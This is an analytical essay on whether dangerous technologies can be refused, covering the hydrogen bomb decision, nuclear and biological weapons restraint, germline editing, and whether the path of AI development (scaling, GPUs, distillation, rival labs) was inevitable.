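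The Soviets may still have gained from knowing that a much larger explosion was possible. The American government had tried to keep Mike out of the news and failed. It is hard to say how much this knowledge hurried them. They already wanted a bomb in the megaton range, and the Layer Cake could not yield much more than one megaton, so they had reason to look for another design whatever the Americans did. York's "most probable" delay of two or three years therefore looks too long, and his worst plausible world looks closer to what one should expect. He had argued that even this world was safe, so his conclusion about the risk still holds, but his hope that restraint would long delay the invention of the superbomb is harder to defend.

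The Soviet discovery also somewhat favours Teller's view over Bethe's, because two groups that started from different designs found the same solution about three years apart. But the Soviets knew that a solution existed, which would have helped them greatly in deciding whether to keep looking.

### The treaty that nobody drafted

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it politically naive, because a president who renounced the superbomb would have suffered terrible political damage if the Soviets had then tested one. Truman was given a choice between holding back alone and going ahead, and Bundy thought he was right to go ahead.

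He complained that the choice was too narrow. The United States could have proposed that neither side test a thermonuclear device large enough for the other to detect. Each side could have monitored the other from a distance, as the Americans had when they detected the Soviet fission test. The ban would therefore not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, the issue over which the control plans of 1946 had failed. Both sides could have kept working on the theory, but since nobody could rely on a superbomb without testing it, the ban would in effect have covered the weapon itself.

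Fermi and Rabi had suggested the essential parts of this in October 1949. Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to say more, and they did not press the idea. He blamed this on secrecy, the habits of officials who spoke only for their own agencies, and the bitterness between the two camps. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed a call to renounce it. Bundy suspected that disgust with Teller's and Strauss's lobbying had pushed him to an extreme. Galison and Bernstein give more weight to Conant, whose firm opposition seems to have persuaded others. Oppenheimer had also warned Kennan that any plan less strict than that of 1946 would cause too much argument within the government to be approved in time.

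Bundy overstates his case when he says nobody presented other choices to the president. The commissioners' November memorandum told Truman that two members of Oppenheimer's committee would forgo the bomb only if the Soviets pledged to do the same. It also said the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners most favourable to the bomb, wanted to approach Moscow before building it. All the parts of a proposal were there, but nobody had put them together, and Truman was in a hurry and unlikely to do it himself.

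A ban would also have had a drawback that Bundy does not mention. The American booster, which both camps supported, relied on a small thermonuclear reaction, and the Americans planned to test it in 1951. They would have had to give up the booster or negotiate an exception, and an exception for small reactions would have made cheating easier. The Soviets would have had to abandon the Layer Cake.

In 1952 a disarmament panel that Acheson had appointed, which included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, made a second attempt. It urged the government to postpone the Mike test and seek a ban on all thermonuclear testing. Bush took the argument to Acheson in person. He believed the first test would end the last chance of an agreement, because after it one side would have the weapon and the other would have to catch up. Bundy, who was not a detached judge because he had been the panel's secretary, praises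 Bush as the only person after Fermi and Rabi who understood this and acted on it.

Acheson refused. By then a workable design existed, the equipment was nearly ready and the military wanted the result. Truman's wishes show how strong the momentum was. According to Galison and Bernstein, he tried to delay the test by a few days, until after the presidential election, but the commission's advisers told him that even this would be too wasteful. Bundy says instead that Truman rejected such a delay as political. The test took place three days before the vote.

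A delay of several months would have changed who had to decide, because Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and Stalin died that March. Nobody on the panel could have foreseen Stalin's death, and his successors would still have had to cancel a test that was almost ready. But Sakharov's judgement was about Stalin and Beria, and Beria was under arrest by the end of June.

### How much room Truman had

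Competition leaves a government little choice when coming second is very damaging, it has many secretive rivals, catching up is slow, and the winner's advantage lasts. Truman's advisers mostly assumed that all these conditions applied to the superbomb, or at least that coming second would be a disaster. Teller wrote that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

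The United States was under less pressure to build the hydrogen bomb first than it might have been. The Soviet Union was the only rival close enough to matter, and it could not have hidden a large test, even if it hid its laboratories. Catching up would have taken the United States two or three years, but the Soviets could not have built an arsenal capable of disarming it in that time. Being first also gave a country little advantage if its enemy could already destroy its cities with fission bombs.

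Truman could not have known York's dates, and the warning that the Soviets might already be ahead was not absurd in 1950. But he didn't need hindsight for the most important point, because Oppenheimer's committee had told him that American fission bombs were enough to answer a Soviet superbomb. He had the authority to ask his military chiefs why they disagreed.

Unilateral renunciation passes three of the four tests of a real choice, with a reservation about politics. The committee had proposed it, Truman had the power to order it, and the country could have remained militarily secure without the weapon. It fails the fourth test if the outcome in question is whether the weapon would be built at all, because the Soviets were going to test the Layer Cake in 1953 and the Americans would then have started work. Renunciation would still have delayed the first superbomb by about three years.

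A joint ban on tests, if it had held, could have prevented the hydrogen bomb for as long as both governments wanted, whereas the option that Truman controlled would not have lasted. But a ban was barely under consideration, and it needed Stalin's consent, which Truman probably would not have got.

Truman could still have offered Stalin a ban in February 1950 without postponing any tests. The Americans had no workable design until March 1951 and tested no thermonuclear reaction until that May, so he could have let the physicists continue their calculations while he waited more than a year for an answer.

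## Have states given up powerful technologies they could have built?

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters he was haunted by the possibility that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Herzog (2025) credits a robust non-proliferation regime for the low number. Kennedy's warning that nuclear weapons would spread was conditional, and he made it while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The low number therefore doesn't prove him wrong, but it shows that the spread he feared was avoidable.

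Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of Bleek's paper says 16), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The other 21 did not, and South Africa, one of the ten, later gave its weapons up. Not all of these 22 countries made a free choice. Germany and Japan were defeated in the Second World War, Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran's intentions are still in dispute.

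### Three explanations

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) complained that most officials and scholars thought the answer was obvious. They believed that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they can't meet in another way, and otherwise do without them. Sagan called this the security model and presented two other models alongside it.

In the security model, a state whose rival gets the bomb must build its own or find an ally that has one. This is a small-scale case of selection by competition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, helps states hold back by giving each more confidence that its neighbours will too.

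The domestic politics model explains nuclear decisions by who gains from them inside the country. Laboratories want money and prestige, some officers want a new mission, and politicians want votes. Sagan's best case is India, which lost a war to China in 1962, two years before China tested a bomb. If the threat had driven policy, India should have started a crash programme or looked hard for a nuclear ally, and it did neither. Homi Bhabha, who ran its Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but he left out the cost of the reactors. The prime minister resisted, and Bhabha's successor stopped the preparations. India tested a device only in May 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was very unpopular. Her defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the test, and her support rose by a third within a month of it. She never explained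 her reasons, so the case for a domestic motive is circumstantial.

According to the norms model, a nuclear weapon is partly a symbol of what kind of country owns it. France took its first two decisions towards a bomb in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that is often used to explain them. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others faced the same Soviet army and built no nuclear weapons. Sagan thinks French leaders mainly wanted France to remain a great power. He argues that by the 1990s the NPT had changed what nuclear weapons symbolized. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet weapons in 1991, but keeping them would not have brought it prestige, because the most recent states to seek nuclear weapons were North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The last weapons left Ukraine in 1996.

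Ukraine is a mixed case, though. Support for keeping the weapons had grown from 18% to as much as 45% in just over a year. Western governments made clear that keeping them would hurt Ukraine economically, and Moscow had never given up control of the launch codes.

Sagan's sharpest criticism is that scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards until they find a threat that "must" have caused it, or a decline in the threat that must have caused restraint. Farago (2025) replies that the security model still explains most cases, because security concerns also influence domestic politics and norms. That is probably true, but if the model counts everything its rivals explain as an effect of security, it becomes very hard to test.

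### Sweden

Sweden was a neutral country across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, and it had uranium, good physicists and an aircraft industry. Its defence research institute began studying the atomic bomb in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The armed forces wanted small ones, to destroy an invasion force in port or as it landed. Sweden planned reactors that would run on its own natural uranium and could supply plutonium for the weapons.

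The governing Social Democrats were split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards building the bomb, his foreign minister Östen Undén firmly opposed it, and the party's women's federation campaigned against it. In 1958 the institute offered the government two programmes, one to design a weapon and one to study protection against nuclear attack. The government refused the first and funded the second. That kept the party together and still let the scientists learn a good deal about bombs, because planning a defence against a weapon requires knowing how it works. By the mid-1960s they understood the design and mainly lacked plutonium. But by then public opinion had turned against the bomb, and many officers had realised that it would use up the money for aircraft and tanks. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

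A simple version of the security model wrongly predicts that Sweden would build a bomb, because Sweden faced a nearby threat and had no treaty with a nuclear power. The model's defenders can answer that Sweden expected help anyway. An official Swedish commission found in 1994 that the country's Cold War governments had secretly prepared to receive Western military assistance. The United States also opposed a Swedish bomb and sold Sweden reactor fuel cheaply on condition of peaceful use, which weakened the case for producing plutonium domestically.

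The domestic politics model is a better explanation, since the 1958 postponement makes most sense as a way to hold a party together. The norms model helps too, but the timing doesn't fit Sagan's account well, because Swedish opinion turned against the bomb before the NPT existed, when he says nuclear tests still brought prestige.

Sweden also gave up the bomb gradually rather than in one major decision. The government kept postponing the question until hardly anyone wanted to build the bomb. Waiting had little downside because reactors took years to build, and it gave opponents time to win.

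### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the bombs had been a response to Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. If attacked, the government had reportedly planned to reveal its arsenal, and perhaps test a bomb over the ocean, to shock the United States into intervening. The threat then receded as a cease-fire held in Angola, Namibia moved toward independence, and the Cold War ended.

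Sagan finds that the dates don't fit the first half of this account. Research on explosive devices started in 1971. Scientists secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and the prime minister approved construction later that year, before the Cubans came. The scientists said they had wanted explosives for mining. Nobody had consulted the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. The military doctrine apparently came later, to give the devices a purpose.

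Sagan is less convincing about why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. He counts it as evidence against the security model that de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. But the agreement on Namibia and the Cuban withdrawal from Angola dated from December 1988, so the nearest threat to South Africa had already shrunk.

The way South Africa disarmed is better evidence for a domestic motive. The government dismantled the weapons before inspectors could watch, and burned the design documents and the record of its decisions before it told the public. This suggests it feared what the African National Congress, or white extremists, might do with a bomb. Both motives probably mattered. De Klerk could have kept the weapons, so he did have a real choice, but by then they were worth little to his government and might soon have belonged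 to its opponents.

### How much depended on the United States

After India's test, American intelligence thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* records that only three did: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The essay gives the superpowers much of the credit. The United States renewed its promises to defend non-nuclear allies in Europe and Asia, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. From 1974, suppliers also agreed on which exports needed international inspection.

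The promises came with threats. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and warned that refusing would put their alliance at risk. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, American officials made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied plutonium for weapons. Without this pressure, both countries might well have continued their weapons programs.

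*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) emphasises supply. A state could in principle have played competing sellers of nuclear technology against each other, but the United States and the Soviet Union prevented this. Civilian nuclear power, which many people expected to spread the bomb, also made it easier for outsiders to restrain a state. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a country with power reactors is more likely to have a secret weapons programme detected, and loses more from sanctions. It calls the old fear of reactors at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", since people who believed it created the controls that made it false. This forecast of inevitability had the opposite effect to those of missile designers and chip makers, who helped to fulfil their own predictions.

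American protection explains only some states' decisions about whether to build a bomb. France had an American guarantee and built one anyway. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes around 1990, which Sagan attributes to new civilian governments that wanted access to world markets. American guarantees and threats seem to have been decisive for South Korea and Taiwan, important for West Germany, one influence among several on Sweden, and marginal for South Africa.

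### Where things stand in late 2026

Still only nine states have nuclear weapons, but the arrangement that limits their spread is under more strain than it has been for decades. The Foreign Policy Association (2026) describes it as voluntary self-restriction, which countries accept because it makes them feel safer. Fewer of them may now feel that way. KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN of worrying reports that countries he did not name were talking about acquiring nuclear weapons. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* notes persistent public support in South Korea and Poland for having nuclear weapons or sharing an ally's.

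Iran is the most urgent case. The United States and Israel struck its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it on 28 February 2026. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the 2025 strikes. That could yield up to ten bombs after further enrichment, and inspectors can't say where it is now. There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a weapon since. Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb* reports that in November the foreign ministry said Iran remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while one member of parliament proposed building a bomb before leaving it. The bombing may delay Iran or persuade it not to build a weapon, but it may also give Iran a reason to build one.

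Cabello (2026) reported on 19 November, in *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*, that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had met and restated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable. Their statement concerns how states use nuclear weapons more than how many states have them.

### Whether a skill can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that weapons design requires a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together rather than by writing it down. In their view, if design stopped and no new generation learned it, a country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of the design knowledge.

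Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers for their 1995 paper "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". The designers described years of apprenticeship before colleagues trusted a newcomer's judgement. Computer models of an explosion were approximate, and deciding when to believe them took experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that the British and Soviet programmes took years even with help from people who had worked at Los Alamos.

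A later episode supports them. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. It had closed the factory, few of the people who knew the process were left, and the records were thin. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product didn't work properly. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that the first makers hadn't known this. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

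There are good objections. The British and Soviet programmes also had to build reactors and wait for plutonium, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain how long they took. And in the 1960s the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they succeeded in this "Nth Country Experiment". They only had to produce a design on paper, though, and manual skill matters most in casting, machining and assembly. Still, a crude bomb clearly requires much less tacit knowledge than a modern warhead.

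"Uninvention" is therefore too strong a word, since anyone who started again would at least know that a bomb can work. A disarmed world might still gain time before anyone could rearm. Some strategists hope that former nuclear powers could deter each other just by being able to rearm. But Ford, a writer quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns that relearning after a long absence can be terribly hard. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, sees this difficulty as useful and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament last.

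### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had factories, stocks and trained staff, and large trials over the Pacific had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people across a wide area.

Biological weapons had serious military drawbacks because germs act slowly, depend on the weather, and may infect the army that spreads them. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that these weapons could be a poor country's substitute for the atomic bomb, so the United States, which already had the bomb, had no interest in showing others how to make them. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Truman had rejected much the same argument when Oppenheimer's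 committee made it against the superbomb.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 with details of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

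So unilateral restraint failed to persuade the main rival, and the ban did almost nothing to restrain Moscow. The United States kept to its decision even after it learned this, and was no worse defended as a result. It had given up the weapons because it judged that they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so its decision did not depend on the ban.

### Editing the human germline

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Any children the girls have could inherit the change. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's virus from reaching an embryo, so the experiment exposed them to unknown risks for almost no medical benefit.

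Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned the experiment within days. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it.

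A private clinic can edit an embryo with equipment that many laboratories own, which makes this ban much harder to police than one on plutonium. It has still held fairly well, and nobody had credibly reported another birth by the end of 2025. Low demand helps, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. The method is also unreliable, because an edit can miss its target or change only some of an embryo's cells. Pressure on the ban may grow as the method improves. In 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups were raising money to work on the technique.

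### Collecting the cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several, including radiological "death dust", weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

He thinks people underestimate how often states show restraint, because unbuilt weapons leave few traces and people tend to assume that abandoned projects could never have worked.

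Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts took a narrower approach, studying three technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to use: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have shown sooner whether Covid vaccines worked in 2020, when ordinary trials had to wait for enough of their tens of thousands of volunteers to catch the virus by chance. Regulators and ethicists were wary, and the first study to deliberately infect people with Covid began only in 2021, after vaccines were already in use. Public opinion and professional ethics can evidently hold back very valuable technologies, including some that would have saved lives.

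The main objection to Maas's long list is that many of the projects were bad ideas, so giving them up took no restraint. No target is large enough to justify a ten-gigaton bomb. His list also attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but petrol holds several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of the time. Japan's restrictions on firearms lasted some 250 years, but the country was at peace with itself and largely closed to foreigners, so nobody was in a position to exploit them.

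Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, but he finds a few in which treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks were decisive. Identifying these cases means asking whether a state refused a technology that was both feasible and valuable to it.

| Case | Feasible? | Valuable to that state? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish bomb | Yes, within a few years | Yes, though less so if the West would have helped | Yes, by repeated postponement |
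| South Korean and Taiwanese bombs | Probably | Yes | Yes, under American threats |
| South African bomb | Yes, it built six | Very little by 1989 | Yes |
| Ukraine's inherited weapons | Partly, since Moscow controlled the launch codes | Yes | Yes, under pressure and for aid |
| American biological weapons | Yes | Somewhat, beside a nuclear arsenal | Yes, unilaterally |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Its leaders thought so | No, despite signing the ban |
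| Heritable genome editing | Only crudely | Not much yet | Mostly |
| Ten-gigaton bomb | Possibly | No | Hardly a refusal |

Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up nuclear weapons programs, are the clearest examples of states giving up a powerful technology they could have built. The American renunciation of biological weapons is nearly as clear. The supersonic airliner that Congress cancelled does not qualify because it was not valuable enough. These are only a few of the 160 candidates, though others would probably also qualify.

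In each successful case, the state had a substitute for the technology it gave up. Sweden expected Western help, South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Mechanize founders say that people can refuse a technology only if it has a good substitute, and these cases mostly support that claim. They also say that nuclear weapons have no such substitute, but for dozens of countries an ally's promise of protection has been enough. Governments made those promises and can withdraw them.

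These states were also refusing a weapon that other countries already had, so their restraint could only affect which countries had it. Feasible and valuable technologies that nobody has ever built are much harder to find. Human reproductive cloning may be the best candidate. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. However, few governments or companies would gain much from one.

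## Was the present path of AI development the only one?

Unlike human cloning, AI that does useful work could benefit nearly every government and company, so somebody would probably have built powerful AI eventually. It is less obvious that powerful AI had to arrive in the 2020s, or consist of large neural networks that a few companies train on enormous collections of text.

### General methods and falling prices

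In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress stalled, and more general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton attributed this to the exponentially falling price of computing, which let methods that could use more of it keep improving.

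The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching a huge number of positions, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

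Sutton chose cases that fit his lesson and did not count the times when more computing failed to help. His argument also leaves the form of AI fairly open. He names two general methods, search and learning, and the 1997 chess computer relied heavily on search but used very little learning. Language models learn, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they absorb a vast amount of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

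If general methods succeed no matter who uses them, separate developers should get similar results at about the same time. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. These figures somewhat overstate the turnover, because they count models rather than companies and treat any increase as a new lead. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini in December 2024, and the two together led for 194 days.

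Chinese and open-weight models are not far behind the leading ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate was three months. These lags are approximate. The index put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, at about 153, with a margin of error from 149 to 160, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

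Leads can also shrink suddenly. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those tests did not necessarily measure the capabilities Amodei meant, so the results don't refute his estimate.

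### What a short lag leaves out

A follower that arrives four months late may have worked independently, or it may have copied the leader. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

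The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and said it made development significantly faster. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied this and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The accusers on both sides have commercial or political interests, but they agree that the technique works.

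Distillation probably doesn't work well enough to explain everything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on patchy evidence, that it can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough.

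A follower can also benefit just from learning that something is possible, as Stalin did from Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained by trial and error to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Several developers followed within months, some using several times less computing. One of them, DeepSeek, had already published the training method it later used for its reasoning model in February 2024. Since DeepSeek had partial results of its own, its success was probably part imitation and part independent discovery.

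The lag between a leader and a follower can therefore be much shorter than the delay that stopping the leader would cause. A follower that matches the leader within four months might have needed 18 months with nothing to copy.

Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" is most plausible if only one American company stops, because other American companies are close behind and do a great deal of original research. If all the American leaders stopped together, the delay could be much longer than the seven months by which China lags.

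### Chips made for games

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each parameter, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with deep networks to recognise images. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

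The main obstacle to neural networks was computer hardware. An ordinary processor carries out instructions largely one after another. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which involves thousands of small calculations that a suitable chip can do at once. Companies had developed such chips to draw video game graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

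Video games therefore probably brought deep learning forward by years. Engineers had built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but these failed because there was no consumer market for them. Gamers later provided such a market for graphics chips. But Google's 16,000 cores also worked, so falling prices would eventually have made ordinary processors good enough. Games also influenced who profited. The graphics-chip maker Nvidia chose to release software in 2007 that let scientists program its chips for other purposes, and it became the main supplier to AI developers.

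Hardware's effect on the form of AI is harder to measure. Capsule networks, designed to help computers recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and she doesn't claim that capsule networks were better.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends her warning to the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models use. If manufacturers optimize their chips for Transformers, developers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one fragment after another. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), however, argues that researchers can influence chip design too, by writing algorithms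 for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which creates a market for it.

Developers have so far been able to pursue text diffusion. Google demonstrated a text diffusion model in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells one that runs on Nvidia's standard AI chips. But these models generally still use a Transformer, so they are a fairly small departure from the present path. A design that needed completely different hardware would be much harder to pursue, since Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million.

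### The bet on scale

It was not obvious in 2020 that making networks larger would keep improving their performance. Hooker, then at Google, compared this approach to building a ladder to the moon. She noted that nearly doubling the size of one image-recognition network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%, and that training OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million or more.

OpenAI had better evidence for language. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as computing increases, roughly as

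L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L measures the error and C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Nobody knew which abilities a model would gain from an 11% smaller error, so paying ten times as much for it was a gamble. OpenAI took it, and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor. Google had invented the Transformer and had far more computing power, but it had not trained a language model nearly as large.

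The formula left plenty of room for mistakes. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, outperformed one four times its size that had been trained with about the same amount of computing.

If nobody had gambled $12 million on training a large language model in 2020, the same training run would have become cheaper every year. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the run would cost $750,000 by 2030, and a well-funded university group could try it out of curiosity. On that assumption, OpenAI's gamble brought large language models forward by up to about ten years, and probably by much less, because other companies could also have paid for the run.

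Drago goes much further, arguing that a few choices, including Google's publication of the Transformer and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, have brought general AI decades closer. He points out that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But their forecasts would also have changed this way if they had overestimated in 2020 how hard the problem was.

### Companies founded out of fear

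In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion, most of which never arrived. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and in March 2023 he set up a rival, xAI, and signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

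Each founder could reasonably say that powerful AI was coming anyway. But together they turned a field that Google might have dominated into one with several well-matched rivals, which is more dangerous in most models of a race.

The decisions of AI companies' founders had the greatest effect on which company came first. Google owned DeepMind, designed its own AI chips and employed the inventors of the Transformer, so it would probably have led without OpenAI. OpenAI's founding also affected when advanced AI was developed, because OpenAI was the company that bet on scale. It had much less effect on the kind of AI that was developed. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and although they left partly over safety, they built the same broad kind of model.

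### Replacing workers or assisting them

The Mechanize founders accept that AI will assist workers for a while, because it is still limited. But they argue that in the long run, a system that does a whole job will be far more competitive than a tool that still needs a worker, so they call the choice between assisting and replacing workers a false one.

Their opponents draw on differential technological development, an idea Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues listed three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that can replace it.

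Drago proposes three alternatives to full automation: AI that learns from one person's knowledge and works only for that person, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and superhuman tools for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Drago sees two ways to steer AI in this direction. The first is through talent. Few people can advance the frontier, and Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, so a small number of them could change what gets built by working elsewhere. The second is through demand, because workers who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These tools would have more customers than automation does, so Drago expects their makers to learn faster, much as solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them. He thinks workers need to start buying these tools soon, because people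 who have lost their incomes can't buy them.

Both sides have something to sell. Drago's company builds assistive AI, and as he points out, Mechanize is recruiting people to work on automation.

The comparison with solar power has a serious weakness, because an assistant and an agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) can run on the same model, while better solar panels do nothing for a coal plant. Money spent on assistants may therefore also improve agents, and records of people working with an assistant can help train the agent that replaces it. Drago's case is stronger for narrow tools like AlphaFold, which are much less useful for automating other work.

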